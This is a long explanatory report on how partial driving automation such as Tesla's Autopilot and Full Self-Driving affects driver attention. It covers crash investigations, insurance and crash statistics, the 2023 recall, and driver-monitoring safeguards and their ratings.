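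Drivers may also overestimate how aware they are when using automation. George Nasser and his colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia had people drive about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation. People with automation rated their awareness of the situation higher, yet travelled farther before reacting to hazards (Downes, 2025, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*). They travelled farther both when they had a hint of what was coming, such as another car's indicator, and when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a sign.

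Driving six kilometres at normal speeds takes only a few minutes, which is far too short to lose driving skills and rather short for boredom to reduce vigilance. Attention therefore seems to drop almost as soon as a person stops controlling the car. Some participants may instead have seen the hazard and waited to see whether the car would respond, in which case they trusted it too much but noticed the hazard as quickly as anyone else. Either way, drivers who feel more aware than usual have no reason to make a special effort to stay alert. Under Wilde's theory, a driver who wrongly believed they were ready to take over would perceive too little risk, even if they had no false beliefs about the car.

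Loss of practice is the hardest of the four explanations to test, because its effects may take years to appear. PACTS (2023), a British parliamentary advisory council on transport safety, calls it a "chronic" effect of automation, as opposed to the "acute" problem of taking over suddenly during a trip. Its examples come from aviation. In 2013 an Asiana Airlines crew had to land in San Francisco without the usual automatic guidance, came in too low and too slow, and hit a sea wall. The airline had encouraged its pilots to rely on automation, and investigators found that the crew did not fully understand the systems they were using.

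This crash could be a case of lost practice or of over-trust, and one accident is not enough to tell which. Pilots also train and requalify regularly, unlike drivers, and they often have minutes to deal with a problem when a driver would have seconds. PACTS recommends following drivers over long periods, but no study described here did so for long enough to show whether regular users of partial automation drive worse in an ordinary car. People in the Volvo study still drove by hand more than 60% of the time, so at that rate they would lose practice slowly.

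### How much inattention cancels the benefit

Distraction need not cancel the whole benefit of automation, because the system handles many hazards on its own. Suppose an attentive driver meets 1,000 hazards that would each cause a crash if nobody responded, and misses 1% of them. Without automation, the driver has 10 crashes. If a system handles 95% of the hazards, 50 are left for the driver. A driver who stays just as attentive then has an average of 0.5 crashes.

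| Share of the remaining 50 hazards that the driver misses | Crashes | Compared with driving attentively without the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 95% fewer |
| 10% | 5 | Half as many |
| 20% | 10 | The same |
| 40% | 20 | Twice as many |

The system's safety benefit disappears once the driver misses 20% of the hazards it leaves to them. That is twenty times the driver's earlier rate of missing hazards, so the system can make up for a lot of inattention. In Evans's formula, missing 10% gives an f of about −0.5 and missing 20% gives −1. A driver who misses hazards out of boredom produces the same f as one who misses just as many because they decided to watch a film.

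The Volvo study can't establish the real miss rate. While Pilot Assist was on, drivers in group C spent a third of their time on other things, such as eating, but they could still look up and see a slow danger developing. Other drivers may look straight ahead and notice nothing. The hazards a system misses may also be harder than average for people to spot, since low sun can blind both a camera and a driver. The system is worth less than the table implies if an attentive driver would have missed many of these hazards anyway, or if it causes hazards of its own, for example by steering out of the lane.

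A better system can even lead to more crashes in this example. If it handles 99% of the hazards, only 10 remain. Suppose drivers see it fail so rarely that they miss 60% of those 10, instead of the 10% they missed with the older system. They then have 6 crashes rather than 5. The effect is limited, because a system that handles 99% would have only 10 crashes with nobody watching, the same number as the attentive driver. The danger is greatest when a system works well enough that drivers stop paying attention but still fails too often to be left unwatched.

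### Claims and crash records

If partial automation makes driving safer overall, cars with it should crash less than similar cars with only crash-avoidance systems. In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, looked for this difference in insurance claims for two groups of cars. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, then examined police reports for the same models.

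HLDI found that Nissan Rogues with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. BMWs with the warning and automatic braking had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Cicchino later found that the BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had a better version of automatic braking, which may account for the larger figure. BMW's partial automation brought no measurable further reduction.

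Insurance claims are a crude way to measure the effect of partial automation. They include scrapes in car parks, although people use partial automation mainly on motorways, and they don't show whether it was on. Cicchino therefore counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent, using data from 17 American states between 2013 and 2022. She analysed motorways and similar roads separately from roads with limits of 35 mph or less.

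Nissan Rogues with partial automation looked safer in this analysis. IIHS (2024) reports that Rogues with automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead at a 49% lower rate than Rogues with no crash-avoidance system. With ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, the rate was 62% lower, which is about a quarter below the rate with automatic braking alone. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention had 44% fewer crashes from drifting out of the lane than Rogues with neither.

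But the reductions were just as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system. Below 37 mph, it centres the car in its lane only when there is another vehicle to follow. If ProPILOT Assist had prevented the crashes, the reductions should have been concentrated on motorways, so the pattern suggests that these cars or their buyers differed in some other way.

Headlights are one likely difference. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist more often had the better of two kinds, and the gap in crash rates was widest in the dark. IIHS had found earlier that the better kind reduces single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, so headlights probably do not explain everything. Careful drivers may also have been more willing to pay for the extra equipment. ProPILOT Assist may still have prevented some crashes on motorways, but then something else must have produced the same reduction on slow roads without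 reducing crashes further on motorways. For BMWs, Cicchino found that partial automation had no significant effect on lane departure crashes on either kind of road.

Partial automation may add almost no safety even when drivers stay attentive, so these results don't establish that inattention cancelled its whole benefit. Automatic braking already prevents many rear-end crashes, and partial automation can only add to that by preventing crashes that automatic braking misses. The two systems rely on similar sensors and may fail in the same situations.

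People may also use the systems too little for any effect to show, as IIHS's *Is automation used where it's intended?* (2019) suggested. In the Volvo study, Pilot Assist was on for about 23% of the motorway time analysed. If a system halved the risk of a crash while it was on, that much use would cut motorway crashes by about 11%. Interstates account for only about 10% of American crashes, so the total would fall by roughly 1%. If the system instead raised the risk by half, the total would rise by about 1%. Insurance records could easily miss either change, so they are a weak basis for calling partial automation either harmless or useful.

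Newer data support crash-avoidance systems but still do not show that continuous steering adds any benefit. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes an HLDI study, published in March 2026, of Mazdas from the 2015–23 model years. Claims fell further as Mazda combined more features and improved them. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports a 13% reduction in property damage claims for automatic emergency braking alone. IIHS credits the larger gains to features such as automatic braking, lane departure prevention and high-beam assist, none of which takes over the driving for long periods.

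Respondents to a survey published in July 2026 ranked misuse of driver-assistance systems among the biggest risks to road safety, ahead of mechanical faults (Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds*, 2026). Such surveys measure what people worry about, not how often misuse ends in a crash. To measure that, researchers need to know whether the system was on when each crash happened and how many miles drivers covered with and without it on the same kinds of road.

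## Crashes with Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla's cars record when their automation is on, so investigators can often reconstruct the last minutes before a crash. The most detailed accounts come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency that investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign legal fault. In the crashes below, drivers did nothing while the car headed for an obstacle that an attentive person would have seen. It is harder to tell why the drivers were not watching, or whether they would have watched in a car without automation.

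### What the two systems ask of the driver

Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving also follows a route, changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights. Both are partial automation systems, so the driver must supervise them throughout. Newer cars monitor the driver through a camera as well as the steering wheel.

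Tesla's product names and advertising have suggested that the driver has less to do. In a caption in a 2016 video, Tesla claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, though its head of Autopilot software later testified that the video was partly staged. Tesla sold its more advanced system as "Full Self-Driving Capability" until March 2024, when it added the word "Supervised". In June 2026 owners discovered that Tesla had also added the word to their old purchase agreements. According to CBT News, NHTSA was concerned that the name Autopilot might mislead people too. In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States, so buyers who wanted automatic steering had to pay for Full Self-Driving.

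In December 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Full Self-Driving would let drivers text, depending on the traffic. Nearly every American state still bans texting at the wheel. If drivers compensate for risk, we would expect them to look at their phones more once the car stops warning them not to.

### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the side of a lorry that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The impact sheared off the roof and killed the 40-year-old driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip. The car sensed his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, or about 1%. It showed him seven visual warnings, six of which led to a chime, but he always responded before the second, louder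 chime.

The Tesla driver's last recorded action was to set the cruise control to 74 mph, 9 mph above the limit. He neither steered nor braked for the next 1 minute 51 seconds, which is more than two miles at that speed. Both he and the lorry driver could see far enough to have prevented the crash.

Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect traffic crossing the car's path. In the owner's manual, it told drivers to use Autosteer only on roads that vehicles enter and leave by slip roads, but the car let the driver use it on a highway with ordinary junctions. The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Autopilot's design had allowed the Tesla driver to stop paying attention for so long.

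"Overreliance" covers several of the explanations in the previous section. The driver used Autopilot where lorries could cross, which suggests he trusted it too much, but half an hour with little to do could also have made him less vigilant. Investigators found no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, though damage made two of the devices hard to examine. Nobody knows where he was looking. He also had nine traffic violations between 2010 and 2015, eight of them for speeding, so he may have been willing to take risks in any car.

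### Mountain View, 2018

A crash in California two years later provides better evidence of what the driver knew. On 23 March 2018 a 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work in a Tesla Model X on a motorway in Mountain View. Autopilot had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes. As the road divided, Autopilot steered left out of the lane into the paved wedge between the motorway and an exit. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the car hit the end of a concrete barrier 5.9 seconds later. With no vehicle ahead to follow, the cruise control had accelerated the car from 62 to 71 mph. The driver did not brake or steer, and he died in hospital.

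A strategy game was open on his phone, and the phone's data use was typical of online play. Logs showed the same game running during his drive to work every day that week. His wife said he never played while driving. The NTSB could not determine whether he was holding the phone, but concluded that the game had most likely distracted him.

He also knew that Autopilot could fail at this spot. Four days earlier he had texted a friend that it had nearly made him hit the barrier again. The car's records show that on the mornings of 27 February and 19 March, Autopilot steered left in what seems to have been the same place and he corrected it within two seconds.

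Over-trust alone therefore does not explain the crash. The game was also running during his drive on 19 March, when he caught the error in time, so he may have concluded that he could play and still look up when he needed to. On the day he died, he had almost three times as long to react as he had needed before. His behaviour fits risk compensation by someone who knew the danger but misjudged his ability to deal with it.

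At Mountain View, the car had sensed no hands on the wheel for about a third of the time that Autopilot was on, compared with almost all of the time at Williston. By that measure the driver was far more attentive than the one at Williston, although he was probably playing a game. The NTSB blamed Autopilot's steering error, the driver's distraction and overreliance on Autopilot, and Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers. Another car had wrecked the crash cushion in front of the barrier 11 days earlier, and the NTSB found that the driver would most likely have survived if California had repaired it.

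After the Williston crash, Tesla tightened Autopilot's warnings and made it switch off if a driver needed three of them. But a very similar crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB again cited overreliance on Autopilot, and criticised Tesla for still not limiting the system to suitable roads.

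### Dropped phones

Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers football team, crashed his Tesla Model S in Palo Alto on 14 July 2026 after turning round to reach for his phone. He had a concussion, three broken ribs and a broken hand, according to Electrek's *49ers’ Shanahan crashed his Tesla on Autopilot reaching for his phone*. In August he told reporters that he had used Autopilot for nine years and had "zero worries" with it on at 20 mph. He believed it was on when he turned round, but did not know whether it had then malfunctioned or he had accidentally turned it off, and he blamed himself in either case (NBC Sports' *Kyle Shanahan says his Tesla was on autopilot before accident* (2026)).

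Shanahan's account fits risk compensation better than vigilance decline. He chose to look away, rather than drifting into inattention, and felt safe doing it, though he said he normally wouldn't do it. Over-trust made that choice more dangerous, since he assumed nothing could go wrong. If he had switched Autopilot off by accident, he was mistaken about whether it was on, and even perfect knowledge of its limits would not have helped him.

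A dropped phone was also central to a lawsuit over the death of 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot and looking for his phone when the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle beside her. His foot was on the accelerator, which kept the cruise control from braking. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said that McGee alone was to blame and that it would appeal. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The jury's percentages divide legal responsibility and don't measure how much Autopilot had changed McGee's driving.

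Drivers can also crash while doing roughly what Tesla asks. Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving unit and trained its safety drivers to intervene, crashed into a concrete wall while using Full Self-Driving with his hands on the wheel. Electrek reports that he first used the system only on highways, then tried it on local roads and kept using it there because it worked so well. He thinks the system had conditioned him. He was not trading safety for anything else he wanted, so declining vigilance or growing trust explains his crash better than risk compensation does.

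One of Uber's automated test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while the employee behind the wheel was streaming a television show on her phone, as she had throughout the trip. The NTSB listed Uber's weak safeguards against complacency among the causes. Paying attention was this driver's job, so even an employer's instruction is not enough to keep a driver watching the road.

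### What a single crash can prove

The Mountain View crash is strong evidence against the idea that drivers will pay attention wherever they know a system is weak. But it cannot show that Autopilot made the driver less careful, because he might have played games in an ordinary car too. The NTSB cites an estimate that 9.7% of American drivers were using some kind of phone at a typical daylight moment in 2018, and very few of them can have had partial automation. Investigators also never hear about most trips on which Autopilot braked for a driver who was looking at a phone.

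Early accounts of a crash can also be wrong. In June 2026 a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a resident, and the driver told sheriff's deputies that automated driving had been on (TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026)). A month later, investigators found that he had overridden the system (Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026)). The official record of Shanahan's crash at first listed the other driver as at fault, a clerical error that police were correcting in July, according to TMZ's *Kyle Shanahan Takes Blame For Car Accident* (2026).

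### The 2023 recall

NHTSA, which can order recalls, first investigated Autopilot after Williston and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA's report on its second and much larger investigation, describes 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside about half of them because the data were poor, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not involved. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. At least 13 fatal crashes involved apparent misuse that Tesla could have foreseen.

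NHTSA concluded that Autopilot gave drivers confidence by doing so much of the driving, but did too little to keep them attentive. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States, for a software update. The update made the warnings larger, checked drivers more strictly near traffic lights and just after they switched Autopilot on, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings. It also added an option to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this option, accidentally overriding the steering would also turn off the cruise control, and the car would slow noticeably.

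By April 2024 NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update, and it opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sorts these crashes into the same three types as before:

| Type of crash | Before the recall | Cars with the update |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a vehicle, person or object ahead | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
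| Lost grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |

If the update had made drivers more attentive, the first type should have become a smaller share of crashes, since attention does less to prevent crashes on slippery roads. The shares hardly changed, but with only 20 crashes, chance could easily hide a large improvement. The table also does not show whether crashes of all types became rarer per mile.

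The agency also had doubts because, with the cabin camera covered, its testers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Another reason was that owners of recalled cars had to turn on the one-pull option themselves, and could turn it off again, even while driving. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 99% (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026)). This figure does not measure whether drivers changed their behaviour.

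### Regulators in late 2026

The American regulator NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving, opening one investigation in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, and another in October 2025 into cars that ran red lights or moved into the wrong lane. According to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the second covered 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes in which 23 people were injured. In March 2026 NHTSA moved a Full Self-Driving investigation covering about 3.2 million cars to the engineering analysis stage, which can lead to a recall (SentiSense's *Shanahan Crash and NHTSA Escalation Renew Scrutiny of Tesla Autopilot*).

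The public learns little about individual crashes from the reports that Tesla must file. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes cases known only from redacted filings, which do not make clear whether Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. The same is true of the crash described in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026), in which a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. Without the missing details, outsiders cannot tell whether a driver ignored the road or had no time to react.

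Other companies' systems have been involved in similar crashes. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on highways that Ford has mapped, and a camera checks where they are looking. These safeguards have not prevented every such crash. In early 2024, Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people, and NHTSA opened an investigation that April.

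Europe has been more cautious about letting drivers take their hands off the wheel. In 2017 the NTSB described a new United Nations rule, intended for 2018, requiring steering systems to warn the driver after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and switch off after a minute. The Williston car had allowed almost six minutes. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, has urged EU countries to take a "precautionary approach" to Full Self-Driving because drivers may rely on it too much.

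### Tesla's case

Tesla argues that a person supervising its software is safer than a person driving without it, which could be true even if every driver became less attentive. Some owners use the software to make up for physical limitations. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* summarises a New York Times report of September 2026 that quotes Carolyn McBride, a 72-year-old who sees poorly at night and says her Tesla kept her from hitting a pedestrian. Tesla reposted a message from a man with cerebral palsy who said that Full Self-Driving let him go wherever he wanted and called it "a guardian angel".

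Drivers like these may have more to gain than others. In the previous section's example, a driver who misses 1% of hazards when driving unaided loses the system's whole benefit if they miss 20% of the hazards it leaves to them, while a driver who misses 3% would have to miss 60%. But if McBride would otherwise stay at home after dark, the system adds trips on which she is poorly equipped to supervise it.

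The New York Times report was mainly about "automation complacency", the tendency to assume that a system can handle anything because it nearly always does. Guy Mangiamele, who runs a car-testing company, told the newspaper that Full Self-Driving might go 500 or 1,000 miles before it made a mistake. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would see one or two mistakes a month.

Tesla's main evidence of safety is its crash rate. It reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot on in the third quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). For Full Self-Driving, it has published a figure of about 5.3 million miles per crash. According to Claims Journal, Musk and the company have said that a Tesla on Autopilot is about ten times as safe as the average American car and five times as safe as a Tesla without it.

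The comparison with the average car is the weaker of the two. The average American car is much older than the average Tesla and more often lacks automatic emergency braking, and the national figure includes teenage and drunk drivers. Tesla also counts mainly crashes in which an airbag or another restraint goes off, which NHTSA says happens in only 18% of police-recorded crashes. If the national figure includes all police-recorded crashes, a tenfold advantage shrinks to less than twofold, even before adjusting for age or equipment.

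Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot avoids most of these problems because the cars and owners are similar, but people use Autopilot mostly on motorways. Interstates carry about a quarter of American traffic but have only about 10% of the crashes, so a mile on an interstate is roughly three times as safe as a mile elsewhere. If owners used Autopilot only on interstates and drove by hand only on other roads, Autopilot would look three times as safe as manual driving even if it had no effect on safety. Adjusting for this would reduce a fivefold advantage to a factor of about 1.7.

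Full Self-Driving also works on city streets, so the type of road should distort its figures less. But drivers still choose when to use it, and may take over in heavy rain or at a junction they know is difficult. Any crashes that followed would count as manual driving. Tesla attributes a crash to Autopilot if it was on at any time in the five seconds before the crash, which solves only part of this problem.

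The insurance records in the previous section showed no clear benefit from systems of this kind, but a modest benefit might not have shown up in them. A fair test would compare the same drivers on the same roads, with the system available in some months and not in others. In May 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for the closest substitute, the weekly miles its cars had driven with Autopilot on and off, before and after each car received the recall update.

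## Safeguards that keep drivers attentive

Drivers may stop watching the road while the car steers because they overestimate what it can handle, because they cannot stay alert with so little to do, or because they decide that answering a message is worth the risk. Each problem needs a different remedy. Clear system names and instructions can correct a false belief but will not keep a bored driver awake, whereas a camera that detects closing eyes might. Drivers who knowingly take the risk are more likely to change if the car turns off the steering assistance in response. Carmakers and regulators use all of these remedies, but they have mostly tested whether cars have the safeguards, not whether the safeguards make drivers more attentive.

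### Names and instructions

Economist Enterprise surveyed more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries for a report published in July 2026. The brake maker Brembo paid for the survey. According to Claims Journal, 30% of the specialists named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, and two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems can do. The 30% figure is hard to act on because it doesn't separate drivers who misunderstand a system from drivers who understand it and take risks anyway.

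Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings for safety, has a separate grading for partial automation, *Assisted Driving* (2026), which includes points for the system's name. A name containing "assist" earns ten points, and a neutral name, such as "Super Cruise" or "BlueCruise", earns five. Names containing "auto", "pilot" or "self-drive" break the rules. Volvo's "Pilot Assist" combines the recommended word with a forbidden one. Carmakers can earn another five points if their advertising does not exaggerate what the system can do, for example by showing drivers with their hands off the wheel. But the grading has 200 points and the grades are 20 points apart, so a bad name alone will seldom lower a car's result by more than one grade.

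Tesla now sells Full Self-Driving in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. It changed the name because of regulators' concerns, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). The new name may help people deciding whether to buy the system, but owners who have watched the car drive itself for months probably rely much more on what they have seen.

Even a short drive can increase people's trust in an automated driving system. Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptance and Trust*, had 30 people try a Mercedes on a German motorway. The car had conditional automation (Level 3), which lets the driver look away but may prompt them to take over. The participants watched a two-minute video about the system and answered questions on it, then used it about five times each, for roughly three minutes at a time. Their average trust rose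 from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale, and they rated their eyes as less important for controlling the car than before the drive.

Some of this change was reasonable, because a Level 3 system allows the driver to look away. But some participants did not understand why the system switched off or refused to start. The message "Road section unsuitable", for instance, did not explain what was wrong with the road. Drivers who get no reason for a refusal learn little about the system's limits.

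A display could warn drivers when they trust the system too much. Liu and Hiraoka propose combining a monitor that estimates how far the driver trusts the car with a program that predicts what the car cannot handle. Their example is older adaptive cruise control that cannot stop the car. If the vehicle ahead brakes and the driver's foot stays away from the pedal, the driver may be expecting the car to stop by itself. However, the car can warn only about failures it can predict. The Tesla in the Williston crash could not have warned its driver about a lorry it had not detected.

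### Sensors in the wheel and cameras on the face

The cheapest way to monitor drivers is through the steering wheel. Some cars measure the slight turning force that a hand applies, and others detect its touch. A force sensor can miss a hand that rests lightly on the wheel and register a hanging weight as a hand, so IIHS's testers strap an ankle weight to the wheel to check whether the system registers it as a hand. Euro NCAP gives no points for hand monitoring to systems that measure only turning force. Neither kind of sensor would detect that a driver with one hand on the wheel is holding a phone in the other.

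Cameras can track the driver's head and eyes. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns their head, from "lizard" movements, in which only the eyes move. A camera that tracks only the head will miss lizard movements, such as a glance down at a phone in the driver's lap. Euro NCAP counts a driver as distracted after a single look away of three to four seconds, or after shorter glances that add up to 10 seconds within half a minute. If dark sunglasses, a cap or a long fringe prevents the camera from tracking the driver, the car must tell the driver within 10 seconds.

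Driver-monitoring cameras work well against texting and could work against sleep, but they do much less about mind-wandering. The introduction to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rule for partial automation, says that monitoring systems look for physical signs and cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else will pass every test, although mind-wandering is one of the main forms of vigilance decline.

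Cameras may not reliably prevent sleep either. In September 2026, a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's monitoring works, after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The films are a good reason to investigate, but striking cases cannot show how often drivers fall asleep or how many others an alarm woke in time.

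When a car detects signs that the driver is not paying attention, it usually shows a message on the dashboard, then adds a sound, and then a vibration or a tug on the seat belt. Drivers respond to these alerts, but they also learn how long they can wait and how to silence the alarm. If the car uses a wheel sensor, they can nudge the wheel without looking up. If it uses a camera, they usually have to look at the road, so what they learn should do less harm. This is a reason to prefer cameras, but it does not prove that they prevent crashes, and fatal crashes have happened in Fords whose cameras were monitoring the driver's gaze.

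Frequent alerts also annoy people who are driving properly, who may switch the system off or stop taking alarms seriously. Euro NCAP requires the monitoring to be on at the start of each journey and to take more than one button press to turn off. It also tests the cars on the road, and its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) allows it to withdraw points if drivers seriously object to a feature.

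### The IIHS ratings

In March 2024, IIHS published the first ratings of these safeguards, covering 14 systems from nine brands. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (IIHS, 2024) reports that none was good. Lexus's Teammate was acceptable, the systems in the GMC Sierra and the Nissan Ariya were marginal, and the other 11 were poor. Both Tesla systems rated poor, but they were running software from before the December 2023 recall.

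The testers covered the monitoring camera with foil, draped cheesecloth over the driver's face, and had the driver look down or hold a foam block the size of a phone. They repeated most tests three times and counted the worst result. A system then received penalty points in seven categories, set out in IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024):

| Category | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
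|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of eyes, head and hands | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Attention reminders | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Emergency procedures | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Lane changes only with the driver's agreement | 0 | – | – | 5 |
| Restarting after a stop | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Shared steering | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Seat belts and crash-avoidance systems in use | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

A total below 10 is rated good overall, 10 to 29 is acceptable, 30 to 49 is marginal, and 50 or more is poor. A system that does not monitor the driver or never gives an alert is automatically rated poor.

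IIHS gives its heaviest penalty, 50 points, to cars that fail at least three of six tests unrelated to driver attention. These tests check, for example, that partial automation will not start if the driver is unbelted or has switched off automatic emergency braking. A car with this penalty is rated poor overall, however well it monitors the driver. IIHS sensibly gives these tests more weight because seat belts and automatic braking have proven benefits and partial automation does not. A poor rating therefore does not necessarily indicate weak monitoring. Both Ford systems met every requirement for reminders and very nearly met those for monitoring, but were still rated poor, so they must have received at least 20 penalty points in other categories.

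GM's Super Cruise had the opposite problem. It was the only system with a complete set of emergency procedures, but it must have lost 15 or more points for driver monitoring. Its marginal rating means that it lost at least 30 points overall. It lost no points for reminders, emergency procedures, or seat belts and crash-avoidance systems, and it could lose at most 20 for lane changes, restarting and shared steering combined.

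For top marks on reminders, a car must alert the driver in two ways, such as a light and a sound, within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging. It must add a third kind of alert or begin slowing down within 20 seconds. Teammate gave its first alerts after four seconds and began slowing down after 16. Seven of the 14 systems did not alert the driver in two ways within 15 seconds.

At 100 km/h, a car covers almost 280 metres in 10 seconds. In the Mountain View crash, the Tesla hit the barrier 5.9 seconds after it began to steer out of its lane. If the driver had looked down when the steering began, an alert after 10 seconds, which would meet IIHS's standard, would have come after the crash. An alert after four seconds, like Teammate's, would have left him less than two seconds to look up, understand what was happening and steer.

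The ratings measure how a car responds to a tester following a script, not how owners behave over months of use. Nobody yet knows whether drivers with a system rated acceptable have fewer crashes than drivers with one rated poor. IIHS does not seem to have published a second round of ratings, and it does not require good safeguards for its main awards. According to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), the Tesla Model Y won the top award in September 2026 for its crash-test results, headlights and crash-avoidance systems.

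### Sharing the steering

Another way to keep drivers from losing attention is to give them more to do. Some systems keep helping with the steering while drivers adjust their position in the lane. Others stop steering as soon as the driver turns the wheel, and the driver may then have to switch the system back on.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist allow shared steering, while GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot do not. Each pair included one system that required hands on the wheel and one that allowed hands-free driving, so the hands-on requirement alone cannot explain the results.

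The owners watched videos from the driver's point of view and said what they would do. When the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, owners with shared steering were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would keep driving hands-free, and 48% less likely when the trailer had been weaving. They were also 26 to 29% more likely to say they would steer towards the far side of the lane.

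Most owners thought that their system allowed shared steering, whether or not it did. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that the design shapes drivers' habits without their noticing. This is plausible, since people soon stop doing something that switches off a feature they like. But with only two brands on each side, the difference could also come from the kinds of customers each brand attracts. In IIHS's earlier survey, users of Nissan's ProPILOT were much less willing than Super Cruise or Autopilot users to do other things while driving, so Nissan may have more cautious customers.

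What people say they would do is also weaker evidence than what they do on the road. The survey presented the trailer to owners and asked them about it, whereas a driver on a real motorway first has to notice it. Shared steering is meant to keep drivers alert enough to do so. Owners may also give the answer they think a good driver would give. The Mercedes study took place in real traffic, but its results on trust also came from questionnaires.

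A carmaker could run a randomized trial of most of these safeguards at little cost. Many cars receive new software over the internet, so the company could give stricter alerts or shared steering to a random half of its cars and record for a year where drivers looked, how they responded to hazards and how often they crashed. Random assignment would rule out self-selection. Tesla could have run such a trial during its 2023 recall, but it updated nearly every car, which left no similar group for comparison. Regulators might reasonably object to withholding a safety fix from half the owners, but they could allow a trial of two versions when nobody knows which is safer.

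### Lockouts and speed limits

A driver who understands the risk and accepts it may respond better to a penalty. IIHS gives top marks for emergency procedures only if, when the driver ignores its alerts, the car slows down within 35 seconds, calls for help, and then locks the driver out of the system for the rest of the drive. Euro NCAP gives four bonus points to cars that lock the driver out after about three distractions within half an hour. However, it caps the total for handling distraction at 20 points, so a car that already has full marks gains nothing by adding a lockout.

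The lockout is a mild penalty, because IIHS's rules let the driver use the system again after restarting the car. It did not deter at least one of the Tesla borrowers, who was locked out repeatedly. A longer suspension, like the week-long one Tesla introduced with the recall, is a harsher penalty for a commuter. But lockouts work better for drivers who choose to look away than for drivers who are struggling to stay awake. A tired driver who loses the system has to steer by hand for the rest of the journey, which could be more dangerous than keeping the system on.

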